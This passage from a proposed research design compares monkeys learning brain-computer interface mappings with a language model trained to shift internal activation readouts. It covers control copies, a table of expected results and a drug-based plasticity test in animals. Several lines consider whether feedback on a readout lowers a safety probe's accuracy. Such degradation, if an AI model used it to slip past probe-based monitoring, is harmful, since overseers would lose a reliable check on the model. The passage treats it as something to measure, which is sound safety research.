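For each v, one copy of the model would train directly on w₁ for 300 updates. A second copy would reach w₁ in stages, training for 100 updates each on readouts 20°, 40° and 60° from w₀, the last of which is w₁. Comparing the two copies after 300 updates holds total training equal. Comparing the second copy after 300 updates with the first after 100 holds training on w₁ equal.

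With the correct gradient, a single layer of connections learns every direction equally fast, so small steps should make little difference. They may matter when the error signal is poor. To test this, researchers would train a further pair of copies on an estimate of w₁ computed from how activity varies with the score. The estimate is proportional to Cw₁. Suppose activity varies independently along w₀ and v, with a standard deviation of 10 along w₀ and 0.5 along v. The estimate is then proportional to 50w₀ + 0.22v, so its cosine with w₁ is only 0.5, and training would push almost entirely along w₀, the old direction. If the standard deviation along v were also 10, the estimate would point exactly along w₁. The researchers would update the estimate as training proceeds, to see whether small steps let it turn gradually towards v.

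Ordinary training also changes activations, so a late-layer readout might move without any feedback on it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's features, directions that each represent a particular pattern in its activations, over 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. Much of the change was in about ten features, and the largest change in a feature's average activation rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27. Each run therefore needs a comparison copy that trains on the same text for the same number of updates but gets no feedback on the readout. This comparison would also show whether the feedback causes a fall in a safety probe's accuracy.

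### What each result would mean

| Result | Supports | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights: at equal range, low-variance readouts move as many units as high-variance ones | Controllability | Variance |
| Frozen weights: at equal range, low-variance readouts move fewer units and no more standard deviations | Variance | Controllability as the whole explanation |
| Frozen weights: only readouts close to a word's direction move | Meaning | Variance or controllability as the whole explanation |
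| Frozen weights: scores alone move nothing, but the menu works | Re-aiming, with a difficult search | The idea that inputs can't move the readout |
| Training: inside and outside readouts need similar numbers of updates | A limit that applies only while the weights are fixed | A lasting manifold limit |
| Training: outside readouts need many more updates, even with the correct gradient | A lasting limit in the network's structure | The prediction from a single layer |
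| Training: small steps help only with the estimated signal | A poor error signal as the obstacle | A general need for small steps |
| Training: a safety probe degrades more than in the comparison copy | Side effects of harmless feedback | The idea that a probe is safe if training never uses it |

Results may fall between the rows of the table. For example, low-variance, wide-range readouts might move half as many units as high-variance ones, which would suggest that both properties matter. The researchers should decide in advance how large a difference would count for or against each account. Otherwise, with two scales, several layers and two kinds of control, they could find some analysis that favours either one.

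If the model can't move the readout for any v in the frozen-weight arm, the experiment can't distinguish between variance and controllability. The topic readout would help to interpret this result. If the model can move the topic readout when the prompt names the topic, the measurements work and the feedback isn't enough. If it can't, something is probably wrong with the set-up.

### Blocking plasticity in animals

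Ji-An and colleagues suggest an animal test with a drug that blocks long-term changes in synapses. The test would be more informative if it included cursor mappings as well as single neurons. Monkeys would learn within-manifold mappings in single sessions and outside-manifold mappings over one or two weeks of small steps, sometimes with the drug and sometimes with a placebo. If quick learning comes from re-aiming, the drug should have little effect on a within-manifold session, although the monkey might remember less of the mapping the next day.

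For the outside-manifold mappings, confining the drug to motor cortex could distinguish two explanations. If learning requires new connections within motor cortex, the drug should stop it. If monkeys learn by finding new commands, they should still improve, because the areas that send the commands can still change. A drug that acts on the whole brain couldn't separate the two, since remembering a new command probably also depends on synaptic changes somewhere.

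Testing single neurons would require two tasks. In the first, an animal on the drug tries to raise one neuron's firing rate. If familiar activity patterns are enough for this, the animal should still be able to do it within minutes. In the second, the animal has to raise the neuron's rate while the rates of many neighbouring neurons stay the same. This may require new patterns, so the drug should interfere more with the second task.

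Drugs that block plasticity can also disturb ordinary signalling between neurons, so the researchers would have to check that a monkey on the drug still controls the cursor normally with the intuitive mapping, and estimate the manifold again while the drug is active. Sadtler and colleagues varied the order of their mappings so that the monkeys couldn't predict which kind was next, and the researchers could vary the order of drug and placebo in the same way.

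The outside-manifold part would take more than five months per monkey, with eight ten-day experiments on the drug and eight on the placebo. With this many experiments, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. That should be enough if the drug prevents learning altogether, but they could easily miss an effect that only slows it.
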